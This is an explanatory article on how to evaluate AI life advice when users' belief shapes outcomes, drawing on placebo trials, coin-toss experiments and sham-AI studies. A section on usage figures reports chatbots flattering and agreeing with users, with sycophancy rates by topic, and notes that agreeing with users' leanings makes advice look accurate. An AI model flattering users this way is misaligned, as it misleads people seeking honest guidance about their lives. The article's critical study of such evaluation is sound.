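# Evaluating AI life advice when users' belief in it affects the outcome

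## What AI life advice is and why its success is hard to judge

AI life advice is what an AI system tells a person about their character, their future or what they should do in their life. People usually get it from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by describing a situation and asking what to make of it. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) places chatbots in a tradition with the oracle at Delphi, court astrologers, tarot cards and coin flips, but notes that chatbots are always available, give highly specific answers and tend to agree with the person asking. It is hard to judge whether the advice is good because the people who took it, who are the obvious source of evidence, can sincerely report success even when the advice wasn't based on any knowledge.

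Suppose an AI adviser secretly picks "do it" or "don't" at random for each user's dilemma, and a language model then writes a few warm paragraphs supporting that choice. Suppose also that 60 of every 100 users follow the recommendation, and that 80% of both those who follow it and those who don't are content afterwards with what they did. Then 48 users followed the advice and are glad they did, and another 8 ignored it and wish they hadn't, so 56 in 100 have grounds for saying the adviser was right. In a survey of only those who followed the advice, the figure would be 80%.

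These numbers are invented, but a real experiment makes them plausible. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt 2020) reports on a website where undecided people let a virtual coin decide for them. The analysis covers 22,511 tosses, on questions from dyeing one's hair to quitting a job or ending a relationship. Two months later, about 63% of respondents had done what the coin directed, where 50% would mean that the coin had no influence. On important decisions the figure was 56%. These people knew they were following a coin. People might well follow random advice more often if they didn't know it was random and it came with a persuasive essay.

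Levitt also asked whether people would make the same decision again. On a scale where 1 means yes, 0 means no and 0.5 covers everyone else, the answers averaged 0.85, so at least 70% of respondents said yes. Answers to a second question, whether they had made the correct decision, averaged only 0.59 on the same scale. Both questions were about the decision, not the coin, and the averages include people who didn't follow the coin. Still, they show how much satisfaction an adviser could take credit for, and how much this depends on the wording of the question.

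On important decisions, people whose coin toss favored a change were more likely to make one and, on average, happier six months later than people whose toss favored staying put. Levitt's participants were mostly fans of the *Freakonomics* books and podcast who were already torn, so the result may not apply to other people. But among people like them, a program that answered "make the change" to everyone would have done better than the coin, even without using any information from their questions. So the fact that advice helped someone doesn't show that it was based on insight into that person.

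### How many people ask, and what they hear

The best public figures on AI life advice come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, reduced to about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automatic classifier identified roughly 38,000 of these (6%) in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. Of those, 76% fell into four domains: health and wellness (27%), career (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%).

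That definition leaves out people who ask only what kind of person they are, or whether an ex will come back, so 6% probably understates AI life advice in the wider sense. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* story about a document that an OpenAI employee gave to the newspaper. The document puts life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. The two companies' products and definitions differ, so the gap between 6% and 15% is weak evidence of a difference between their users.

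Individual users also seem to be asking AI to make more of their judgments for them. Cheng and colleagues analyzed 140,834 messages that 52 people donated from their chat histories, dating back as far as December 2022. Among messages on subjective personal questions, the odds that a person asked for a verdict, a decision or finished wording, rather than options or considerations, rose by about 40% a year. The comparison follows the same people over time, but 52 volunteers who already used chatbots for personal matters are weak evidence about the public.

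Anthropic also measured sycophancy, which means agreeing with people or praising them more than the facts warrant. It used a Claude model to assess whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. Staff checked only a small subset of the ratings by hand. Sycophantic behavior appeared in 9% of guidance conversations overall, in 25% of those on relationships and in 38% of those on spirituality. The rate was 18% in conversations where users pushed back and 9% where they did not.

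Sycophancy matters for evaluation because agreeing with users is an easy way to be right. People have some idea of what they are going to do. In Levitt's experiment, participants who rated themselves ten percentage points more likely to make an important change were about six percentage points more likely to make it. If an adviser detects which way users are leaning and recommends that, they will follow its advice more often than they would follow a coin toss, and they will complain less.

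A favorable poll tells us little about whether AI life advice worked. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026) reports a poll by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, in which more than half of the adults who had turned to AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family. This shows how people felt about the advice, but not what would have happened without it. Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts can't show this either: "did Claude change anyone's mind, and who would they have asked instead?" The company proposes to interview people after they have received guidance. Interviews would show what people did next, but not what the same people would have done if they had never asked.

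### Descriptions, forecasts and recommendations

Life advice can include descriptions of the user, predictions and recommendations, often together, as in "You avoid conflict. You will leave within a year anyway. Take the job." Each kind of statement is right or wrong for different reasons.

"You avoid conflict" describes the user as they are today, so whether it is true doesn't depend on what they do later. But it is true of so many people that an AI can get it right without knowing anything about the user.

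"You will leave within a year" is a forecast that anyone can check once the year is over. But the person it concerns may leave partly because they read it.

"Take the job" is a recommendation, so it is neither true nor false. It is good advice if taking the job goes better for this person than turning it down would have, but no one can observe both outcomes. What counts as better also depends on the person. Cheng and colleagues observe that many such questions have no agreed ground truth, because the answer depends on the user's values and on circumstances that keep changing.

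A user who says "it was right about me" may be endorsing any of the three, or just the general tone. Existing classifications don't always help an evaluator tell them apart. Cheng and colleagues sort requests by what the user wants from the system, and one of their categories holds both moral judgments ("was my manager unfair?") and predictions. That works well enough for counting requests, but an evaluator who is testing answers has to separate the two, because later events can show that a prediction was wrong but not that a judgment about fairness was.

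### How advice comes to look accurate

Suppose the user in the example takes the job and, a year later, calls the advice accurate. The user's belief in the advice can produce that judgment at three points, even if the adviser had no insight.

Users reading the advice can show Barnum acceptance, which means rating a description as accurate and personal although it would fit almost anyone. The psychologist Bertram Forer's students did this in a classroom experiment in the 1940s. A user who reads "you avoid conflict" supplies the evidence themselves, perhaps by remembering a phone call they never returned. They then have some trust in the adviser before anything in their life has changed.

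Expectancy is what a person expects an intervention to do for them, and it can change how they act, how they feel and what they report while following advice. Someone who expects the new job to suit them may introduce themselves to more colleagues, sit out a bad first month and give an ordinary week a higher score. The first two make the job itself go better, while the last changes only the score. The belief effect is what the user's belief about the advice causes, with the content of the advice held fixed. The content effect is what the advice causes through what it says, with belief held fixed.

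Users may later engage in retrospective rationalization, reinterpreting the choice or its result so that the advice appears to have been right. For example, a user who took a job that went badly might say it "taught me what I really want". It is unclear how strong this tendency is in practice. In the working-paper version of *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) worried that people who had made a change that involved sacrifices would convince themselves they were happy about it, so he compared their answers with those of a friend or relative they had named in advance. The friends and relatives gave similar ratings of the participants' happiness, so Levitt found little sign of exaggeration, though they may have heard the same flattering account from the participants. Levitt also did not ask them whether the decision had been correct, which is the judgment hindsight can most easily distort, and he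 later regretted the omission.

Two more routes need no belief at all. One is regression to the mean: when two measurements of the same thing are imperfectly correlated, an extreme first value tends to come before a less extreme second one. People often look for advice when things are going unusually badly, and unusually bad spells tend to ease. The size of the effect is easy to work out. If scores are about equally spread on both occasions, then

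expected later score = average + r × (first score − average),

where r is the correlation between the two occasions. In Levitt's data, happiness at two months and at six months correlated at 0.465, and the average was close to 7 on a ten-point scale. For someone who starts at 3, the expected later score is 7 + 0.465 × (3 − 7), or about 5.1. That is a gain of two points, and advice appears nowhere in the calculation. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that such gains easily pass for the effect of a program when there is no equivalent comparison group. A chatbot that people consult on their worst evenings is in exactly that position.

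The other route is survey self-selection, in which satisfied users are more likely to answer. If an adviser pleases half of its 1,000 users, and 30% of the pleased users and 10% of the displeased ones answer a survey, the company receives 150 good reports and 50 bad ones and announces 75% satisfaction. Levitt could measure a milder version of this because participants' friends sometimes replied when the participants did not. About 86% of participants whose friends reported that they had followed the coin toss answered the two-month survey themselves, compared with about 80% of those whose friends reported that they had not. Levitt estimated that this gap alone might account for a fifth of the coin's apparent influence. People who had made a change and were doing well were also more likely to reply than others. Because Levitt's participants had all agreed beforehand to be part of a study,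 a pop-up asking users for a rating could easily draw a less representative group.

### Control groups, placebos and blinding

Medicine faces all of these problems, and its standard solution is the randomized trial. Researchers assign a treatment at random, so that the groups differ at the outset only by chance. The control group, which doesn't get the treatment, shows what would have happened anyway, including regression to the mean. A placebo looks like the real treatment but lacks the active ingredient. A placebo effect is improvement caused by expecting benefit, and a nocebo effect is harm caused by expecting harm. Blinding keeps patients, staff or analysts from knowing who received what.

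A trial of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, shows how these parts work together. In *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects they found intolerable. Each received twelve bottles, one per month, in random order. Four held a statin, four held identical-looking placebo tablets and four were empty, so each person served as their own control. Neither the participants nor the staff who dealt with them knew which tablets were which, though they could tell when a bottle was empty. Participants scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 on a phone each day.

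The average symptom score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. The statin raised the score by 8.3 points and the placebo raised it by 7.4. The researchers calculated the ratio of the placebo increase to the statin increase as 0.90. In this group, which had abandoned statins before the trial, about nine tenths of the extra symptoms on the statin also occurred on placebo.

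These patients' symptoms were real, but the patients were wrong about the cause, and paying closer attention would not have corrected them. Symptoms came on when they started the tablets and eased when they stopped, often within three days, and the pattern was the same for placebo as for the statin. That sequence feels like proof to someone living through it. A user who says "I took its advice and things got better" is relying on the same kind of sequence.

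For AI life advice, the equivalent of the empty bottle is no advice, and the equivalent of the placebo is sham advice, which looks real but lacks the feature being tested, such as knowledge of the user. The coin-flipping adviser would be a sham of this kind. If its users are as satisfied as those of a genuine system, and fare as well, then the genuine system's information about its users has made no detectable difference. This comparison is harder to arrange than one between tablets. A statin and a placebo can be made to look identical, so patients can't tell which they are taking, but users have to read advice for it to work, and they may notice that sham advice doesn't describe them.

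## Deciding what to test and whether benefits from belief count

In a hypothetical trial, one group of users gets a chatbot's advice, a second gets swapped advice, which the chatbot wrote for somebody else, and a third gets none. Six months later, the first two groups have each gained six points on a 100-point scale of life satisfaction, and the third has gained two. The chatbot's knowledge of its users made no difference, but users who got either kind of advice gained four points more than those who got none. An evaluator would call the product a failure after comparing real advice only with swapped advice, but a success after comparing it only with no advice. The evaluator therefore has to choose the question before the control group, and that means deciding whether a benefit should count if it comes from believing in the advice.

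### Explanatory and pragmatic trials

Medical researchers have had names for these two questions since the 1960s. The statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch (1967), in *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials*, called a trial explanatory if it tests whether an ingredient works the way its advocates suppose, and pragmatic if it tests which of the available options leaves people better off. They thought most trials of their day were badly formulated, because the people planning them hadn't decided which kind they wanted.

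The James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* retells an example in which doctors want to compare radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy that follows 30 days of a drug meant to make the tumor more sensitive. To find out whether the drug sensitizes the tumor, they should start radiotherapy on day 31 in both groups, so that the drug is the only difference. But outside a trial, no doctor would make a patient wait a month for nothing, so a trial of which plan is better for patients should start radiotherapy at once in the group without the drug. The two trials could well have different results, since the drug might sensitize the tumor but not enough to make up for the delay.

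The same problem comes up with AI life advice. Suppose a chatbot asks users forty questions before it advises them. Some people will work out what they want while answering, whatever advice follows. In an explanatory trial of the advice, everyone would answer the forty questions and half would then receive sham advice. In a pragmatic trial, the comparison group would do whatever they would have done without the chatbot, such as talk to a friend, and usually wouldn't answer a set of questions like this.

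An explanatory trial uses a placebo so that both groups believe the same thing, while a pragmatic trial counts the effects of belief as part of the treatment. People disagreed about whether to count them long before modern trials. In 1781 Franz Mesmer, who claimed to heal people in Paris with "animal magnetism", proposed assigning patients at random to him or to ordinary doctors. He was sure that his patients would feel better, and he may have been right. But everyone would have known who was treating whom, so the trial could not have separated the effects of magnetism from those of suggestion. The royal commission that investigated him wanted to know whether animal magnetism existed, and its blinded tests found no evidence that it did.

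The choice also affects whom evaluators recruit and whose results they count. A pragmatic trial should recruit people like those who would use the service. It should also use intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they started in, including those who close the chat after one paragraph. This is now the usual main analysis in explanatory trials too, because excluding people who quit can make the groups no longer comparable.

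A pragmatic trial can also be smaller. Schwartz and Lellouch pointed out that someone choosing between two equally good treatments loses nothing by picking either, so they only need to avoid picking a worse one. If the true difference between two AI models is a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, a conventional trial needs about 390 users per group. That allows a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists and a 20% risk of missing the real one. If the evaluator instead picks whichever model scores higher, about 135 users per group will keep the risk of picking the worse one to 5%. The evaluator then knows which model to offer, but hasn't shown that the models differ.

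### The case for counting belief

People ask for advice because they want their lives to go better. Someone who asks whether to take a job wants a good working life and probably cares little how the advice helps them get one. If confidence in the advice makes them more outgoing with new colleagues, the friendships that follow are real, and a human mentor who had given the same encouragement would get full credit for them.

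Psychotherapy researchers have argued over a similar question since 1936, when the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig observed that very different therapies had comparable results and suggested that they worked mainly through what they had in common. In the 1960s Jerome Frank listed four common factors: a working relationship, a believable explanation of the problem, a structured procedure and a healing setting. A chatbot can supply at least the explanation and the procedure. In Bruce Wampold's more recent contextual model, therapy helps through a caring relationship, the hope that a credible explanation creates, and the healthy actions that therapists encourage. If Wampold is right, a trial that subtracts the effect of expectancy leaves out part of the therapy's own benefit.

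Nobody knows how large that part is. A widely repeated pie chart from 1992 attributes 30% of patients' improvement to common factors, 15% to placebo effects, 15% to specific techniques and 40% to events outside therapy. Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019) point out in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* that no empirical evidence supports these percentages. An earlier meta-analysis by Cuijpers and others attributed about half of the improvement to nonspecific factors and about a sixth to specific techniques, but the 2019 review also warns against relying on those figures, partly because researchers' loyalty to particular therapies had influenced the results.

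The Dodo's verdict is disputed. *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence* restates its supporters' view that therapy has a large average effect and that differences between therapies are small. Cuijpers and colleagues found that some meta-analyses fit this view and others don't. In one, a therapy that uses guided eye movements outperformed cognitive behavioral therapy by 0.43 standard deviations. Even equal results wouldn't show that therapies work in the same way, since two techniques can produce the same result through different mechanisms. Cuijpers and colleagues conclude that it is still unknown whether therapies work through common factors, specific ones or both.

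Serious researchers treat expectancy as a legitimate part of a treatment, so an evaluator of AI life advice has precedent for doing the same. But expectancy is only one of the common factors, which also include empathy, feedback and practice. Even if common factors did account for half of therapy's effect, the effect of belief could be much smaller.

### Why belief may not be enough

One objection to counting benefits from belief is that harmful advice would produce them just as well. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded to put their savings into a friend's restaurant may work harder and sleep better until it closes. *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* describes a close parallel in medicine, a trial presented by the placebo researcher Ted Kaptchuk in which 46 people with asthma received an albuterol inhaler, a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture and no treatment.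 Results on a breathing test improved by about 20% with albuterol and by about 7.5% under each of the other three conditions. Yet patients reported 50% relief with albuterol, 45% with the placebo inhaler, 46% with sham acupuncture and 21% with no treatment. Patients who went by how they felt would have been content with the placebo inhaler, even though it improved their breathing no more than no treatment did.

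Those who would count benefits from belief can reply that a pragmatic trial measures harm as well as benefit, so the restaurant's failure would be included in the results. This reply is good if the evaluator checks people's finances as well as their mood and waits long enough to see whether restaurants fail, but it doesn't justify using a satisfaction survey.

Benefits from belief also can't show which of two models is better. If belief produced all of the benefit, any two models with the same name and manner would do equally well, and both would beat no advice. A company that tested each new model only against no advice could keep reporting success while its models got worse. The pragmatic solution is to randomly assign users to the old model or the new one and keep whichever leaves them better off. This is enough to decide which model to offer next month, but it doesn't show whether the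 winning model's advice reflected a better understanding of people or was just worded more confidently. Confident wording would make a worse model's advice more persuasive too. To find out, developers need a study that varies the content of the advice and users' belief in it separately.

The benefit from belief may also fade. The best evidence comes from *Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression* (2025), a trial that randomly assigned 3,936 adults with mild symptoms of depression to twelve groups. Nine groups learned one or two of five skills, such as planning enjoyable activities or solving problems step by step, and three served as different kinds of control. This let the researchers estimate what each skill added to the effect that all the programs shared. At week 6, the shared effect lowered depression scores by 0.18 standard deviations, and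 individual skills lowered them by a further 0.16 to 0.28. By week 26, the researchers could no longer detect the shared effect, while the skills' effects were 0.22 to 0.34.

The researchers see this as evidence against the Dodo's verdict, and it does suggest that the benefits of content can outlast those of encouragement. It is weaker evidence about belief, because the shared effect included weekly self-monitoring and encouraging emails as well as any placebo effect. Participants also knew what they were getting and rated themselves, and the researchers added the week-26 analysis after the fact.

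Back-pain trials of open-label placebos, which patients know to be inert, have had mixed results. *Open-label placebo for chronic low back pain* (2021) reports that 55 patients still had less pain and disability about five years after taking such pills for three weeks. But *Placebos in clinical care* points out that the researchers followed up only people who took the placebo, so how the others fared is unknown. In a different trial, researchers followed up 89 patients from both groups after three years and found no difference between the groups in pain, disability or mood. In *Open-Label Placebo Injection for Chronic Back Pain With Functional Neuroimaging*, patients given the injection reported less pain just after treatment than those in usual care, but the difference was not significant over the whole follow-up year.

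A fading benefit is less of a problem for some kinds of advice than for others. A person who needed confidence to get through the first month of a job still has the job when the confidence wears off. Levitt likewise measured gains in happiness six months after a single coin toss. But for someone who consults a chatbot every week about the same unhappy marriage, as for a patient with back pain, a benefit that disappears within months is a serious shortcoming.

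The last objection is about honesty. A company that tells people "our AI understands you", when a text written for a stranger would have helped them as much, is selling something it doesn't have. Satisfied customers don't make the claim true, just as they wouldn't make sugar pills the drug named on the bottle. The company could change its claim. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* notes that theorists can decide whether factors such as expectation belong to a treatment according to the theory they propose and test. If the company claimed only that its chatbot gives people the confidence to act, then confidence would be the active ingredient and would count in full. But the benefit might disappear once the company described the chatbot more honestly.

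### Whether the benefit requires deception

Open-label placebo trials test something close to this. For *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues recruited 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome. They gave 37 of them a bottle of capsules marked "placebo pills", to take twice a day for three weeks. The other 43 got no treatment but had the same amount of time with a doctor or nurse. Before learning their group, all the patients heard that the capsules contained no medication. They also heard, over about fifteen minutes, that the placebo effect is powerful, that the body can respond automatically, that a positive attitude helps but isn't necessary, and that taking the pills faithfully is critical.

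After three weeks, 59% of the placebo group and 35% of the untreated group said they'd had adequate relief. On a seven-point scale where 4 means no change and 5 means slightly improved, the averages were 5.0 and 3.9. Most patients seem to have understood the label. Of the 29 who answered when asked what was in the pills, only one suggested a possible test medication, though five said they didn't know.

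The design has an obvious weakness because the researchers advertised a "mind-body" study, told all the volunteers how well placebos work, and then gave more than half of them no placebo. *Placebos in clinical care* argues that such briefings bias the results of open-label trials in general. Kaptchuk and colleagues asked the untreated patients whether they were disappointed, and 9 of the 38 who answered said they were, at least a little. Since patients reported every outcome themselves, even mild disappointment could have widened the gap between the groups.

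Later trials also found a benefit, though a smaller one on average. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) pooled 60 randomized trials with 4,648 participants. Open-label placebos improved outcomes by an average of 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.44). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the placebo group did better than about 64% of the control group. The gain was 0.39 on outcomes that participants reported themselves, but only 0.09 on objective outcomes, such as physiological measurements and behavior, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.29 that includes zero. Half of the trials lasted a week or less, and the reviewers rated only two of the 60 as having a low risk of bias.

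So people can feel better without anyone deceiving them about what they are taking. It is harder to say how much deception would add, because Fendel and colleagues excluded comparisons with deceptive placebos. They cite an earlier meta-analysis in which deceptive placebos improved patients' reports by 0.26 and observers' ratings by 0.13, but those figures come from different trials and patients.

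Researchers can also tell patients that a pill is a placebo and still do a lot to persuade them that it will help. In trials where researchers talked up the placebo effect, the average gain was 0.38. In the few where they didn't, it was 0.11, though that difference could be due to chance. The equivalent for a chatbot might be a notice such as "This advice isn't based on your details, but many people find that reading it helps them decide." We don't know whether that would work, because users who learn that a text isn't about them may stop reading it, whereas patients can swallow a pill whatever they are told about it. The claim that many people find the advice helpful also needs evidence. The company would have to run a pragmatic trial in which users see the honest notice, because a trial that tells them "our AI understands you" measures the benefit of a different product.

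### Matching the comparison to the question

Benefits that come from users' belief should count when deciding whether to offer a service, provided that users hear only true claims about it and the evaluator also looks for harm. These benefits should not be treated as evidence that an AI understands anyone. A company that claims both that its service helps people and that its AI understands them needs a different kind of trial for each claim.

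Even then, the answer depends on the control group. In the smartphone trial, learning to plan enjoyable activities beat a waiting list by 0.63 standard deviations, general health information by 0.48 and a weekly symptom check by 0.29. Sioziou, Stefanou and colleagues likewise found in *Cognitive behavioural therapy compared to control conditions in treating bulimia nervosa* that the therapy's advantage was considerably smaller over active controls such as self-help than over waiting lists. An evaluator who reports that advice works should therefore state what it was compared with.

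Whether benefits from belief count matters only when testing whether advice helps. Testing whether a description is true or a forecast is accurate requires keeping the user's belief from influencing the result.

| Question | Comparison that answers it | Does benefit from belief count? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the description true of this user? | The user's description against descriptions of other people, with judges who know the user but not which text is whose | No |
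| Is the forecast accurate? | Dated forecasts that the user hasn't seen against what happened, and against a simple guess from how often such things happen to similar people | No |
| Does the content help? | Real advice against sham advice, with users believing the same about both | No, because it should be equal in both groups |
| Does the whole service help? | An offer of the service, described truthfully, against what people would otherwise do, counting everyone who got the offer | Yes |

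## How much the label "AI" changes expectations and results

If believing in an AI had little effect on people's results, an evaluator could skip sham advice and compare a chatbot's users with people who got no advice. Several research groups have tried to measure the effect of this belief by telling people that an AI was helping them when it was doing nothing. They usually compared results with this sham AI to results when people knew they had no help.

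The experiments measured up to three outcomes: what people expected beforehand, what they reported afterwards and how well they performed. Belief can change one of these without changing the others. For example, someone may expect an AI to improve a career decision, and later report that it did, without having made a better decision.

### Experiments with AI that did nothing

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to unscramble words while an AI supposedly adjusted the difficulty. They recruited 369 people online for their first experiment and analyzed data from 255, excluding the others mainly because they had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers told one group that the AI would choose easier puzzles after mistakes and harder ones after correct answers. They told another that it would read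 their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam, and a third that they would get no help. In fact, everyone received the same 20 puzzles in random order.

People with the mistake-based AI expected to do better than people without help, and afterwards they still rated their performance higher. The webcam AI had no significant effect on either rating. People solved 71% of the puzzles with the mistake-based AI, 68% with the webcam AI and 71% without help, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

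For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 100 people and analyzed data from 75. Each person had 40 puzzles with the webcam AI supposedly on and 40 without it. On average, they expected to solve 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without it, but they actually solved about 24.5 and 24.3. Their average prediction was almost exactly right for the AI round and too low for the other. Even after both rounds, they believed they had done better with the AI.

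People who expected a bigger boost from the AI also tended to get one, with a correlation of 0.28. Kosch and colleagues controlled what they told people but not how much people believed it, so the correlation doesn't show that stronger belief caused the bigger boost. Practice could produce the same correlation, because people who did the AI round second had good reason both to expect more and to solve more.

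Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to lower expectations as well as raise them. Their 64 participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and chose which of two letters it had been. They did this 200 times with a sham AI "active" and 200 times with it "inactive". Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let the AI adjust the pace to their stress. About half had read that the system improved performance and reduced stress, and the others that it worsened performance, increased stress and was unreliable.

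Both groups were optimistic. Across their estimates from before and after the task, participants put their scores at 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. But when asked afterwards whether the AI had improved their performance, they were neutral on average. They did perform slightly better with it, responding in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and getting 90.1% right instead of 89.4%. For comparison, practice made them 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

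Even that small gain, 0.12 standard deviations, is uncertain. In a sample this small, comparing each person's two averages would not have distinguished it from chance. The researchers detected it by analyzing more than 22,000 responses with a model that allowed people to differ in speed but assumed the AI affected everyone's speed equally. This assumption can make an average effect look more certain than it is.

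The negative description may have failed partly because people didn't take it in. In an online follow-up, 90 people read only the negative description, and the researchers measured only their expectations. Those who could continue without understanding it expected to get about 20 more answers right out of 200 with the AI. Those who first had to answer questions about it correctly expected about three more, which was indistinguishable from no improvement, but they still expected to be faster and to do better overall. A disclaimer such as "this chatbot may be wrong" therefore won't reliably remove high expectations, especially if nobody checks that users have read it.

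In *The placebo effect of human augmentation* (2023), Villa, Kosch and colleagues studied decision-making with a card game. Thirty people played it wearing a cap of electrodes, and each card they turned over could earn a few points or lose hundreds. In one round, they believed that an AI was tuning inaudible sounds to sharpen their thinking, but there were no sounds. The 27 people with usable data expected to score 480 points with the sounds and 347 without, and after playing they still thought the sounds had helped.

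On average, the supposed enhancement had no clear effect on how many cards people turned over, although the paper's subtitle says that expecting enhancement increases risk-taking. Only people who expected to gain more from it took more risks when they thought it was on. The researchers didn't assign people to high or low expectations, so some other difference between the two groups may explain this. The game was also rigged, so the scores don't measure skill.

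In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, the same mouse supposedly improved by predictive AI, and the same mouse supposedly guided by AI and a biosensor. The order varied by student. On a seven-point scale, the students rated their expected performance at 3.6 with the ordinary mouse and about 5.6 with each of the supposed AI versions.

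After using the mice, the students reported no significant differences in workload or usability. The biosensor version had the lowest average usability score, 73 out of 100, compared with 83 for the ordinary mouse. Error rates were between 8% and 9% for all three, and a combined measure of speed and accuracy barely differed between them. Yet in interviews students called the predictive mouse "smoother" and "faster", so an evaluator with only the interviews would have concluded that the AI worked.

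Belief raised expectations in all four studies, but its later effects were less consistent.

| Study | People analyzed | Expectation beforehand | Self-report afterwards | Measured performance or behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first experiment | 255 | Higher for one of two sham AIs | Higher for the same one | No significant difference |
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | 75 | Higher | Higher | No significant difference |
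| Kloft and colleagues, laboratory study | 64 | Higher, even after a negative description | Higher score estimates, but neutral on whether the AI helped | About 1% faster and slightly more accurate |
| Villa and colleagues | 27 | Higher | Higher | No clear average effect on risk-taking |
| von Felten and colleagues | 28 | Higher | No significant difference on questionnaires | No significant difference |

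### Beliefs about chatbots

Conversations about mental health are closer to life advice than puzzles are. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues asked 310 people to talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. They told one group that it cared about users' well-being, another that it had no motives and a third that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on the language model GPT-3, and the other half talked to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

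Zewe's *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of the first group believed the chatbot was caring and 79% of the second believed it was neutral, but only 44% of the third believed it was manipulative. The first group also rated their chatbots higher for mental health advice, although all the groups used the same chatbots. These are self-reports, so they don't show whether anyone's mental health improved.

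The descriptions also changed the conversations. People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more positively, and it replied more positively, with the difference growing as they talked. The opposite happened when people thought it was manipulative. The descriptions had stronger effects with GPT-3 than with ELIZA.

Evaluators of a live chatbot can't easily measure the effect of users' belief while holding the advice fixed. If they tell half the users that the chatbot understands them, those users will write different things and so get different advice. If those users later do better, their belief may have helped them directly, or it may have improved the advice by leading them to give the chatbot more information.

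Quality labels may matter even when people know they are using AI. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered people a choice between a chatbot with five stars for performance and one with three. Both ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini. The main analysis covers 173 people who also saw energy ratings, which gave them a reason to choose the three-star version, and 68 of them did. Their median satisfaction score was 5.33, compared with 6.00 among those who chose five stars, and they also rated the chatbot's quality lower. The number and length of prompts did not differ significantly between the groups, though the study had little chance of detecting a difference.

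The stars may not have caused the whole gap, because people chose their own chatbot, and those who gave up performance to save energy may already have been harder to please. But if even half the gap came from the stars, a company could raise satisfaction by a third of a point by announcing a "more capable" model, even if nothing had improved. Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* similarly warns that belief may amplify or mask subtle differences between versions of language models.

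### Why the results conflict

Findings differ partly because researchers compare AI with different alternatives. In the sham-AI experiments, the alternative was no help, and the label made people more optimistic. When the alternative is a person, the label can have the opposite effect. Von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment on video games in which players preferred stories they believed a human had written. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a mild average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion varied with the wording of the label and the domain, and they argue that it is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

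Another meta-analysis, covering more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, suggests when to expect aversion to AI. As MIT's *How we really judge AI* explains, Jackson Lu and his co-authors propose that people favor AI only if they think both that it is more capable than humans and that the task doesn't require personalization. For example, people tend to prefer AI's forecasts of a product's sales, according to MIT Sloan. Advice on whether to leave a spouse is at the other extreme. So an AI label might raise expectations in a trial that compares a chatbot with no advice, and lower them in one that compares it with a counselor. But people who already confide in chatbots may react differently from the general public.

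Familiarity may also matter. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that their students' experience with mice could explain why high expectations didn't affect their questionnaire answers. Someone who has used a mouse for fifteen years has a good idea of how it should feel. Most people lack a comparable standard for judging advice about a divorce, so they may rely more on what they have heard about the adviser.

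Some of the studies were also too small to detect small effects. Von Felten and colleagues planned their study of 28 people to detect a medium-sized effect. A study comparing each person's averages in two conditions would need about 550 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.12 standard deviations in Kloft's experiment. The two studies could therefore be measuring the same tiny effect on performance, or no effect.

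Some of the reported benefit may come from demand effects rather than belief. These occur when participants work out what a study is about and respond the way they think the researchers want. *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* compares ignoring demand effects to using contaminated Petri dishes. A person who has just been told about a cutting-edge AI can easily guess which answer would please the researchers, and can give that answer without believing it.

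Kloft and colleagues argue that demand effects can't explain their results, because people who had read that the AI would hurt their performance still rated it favorably. That counts against participants simply repeating what they had read, but they may assume that researchers who build an AI hope it works, even when the instructions are discouraging. They could also try harder while a screen shows that the AI is active, which would improve their measured performance. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) warns that researchers often don't control for demand effects, particularly with objective measures such as performance.

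Some evidence from other fields is reassuring. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites work by Mummolo and Peterson, who ran experiments with more than 12,000 people and found that telling participants the hypothesis didn't change the results. But those were survey experiments, and people may feel more pressure to please a researcher who has attached electrodes to their fingers.

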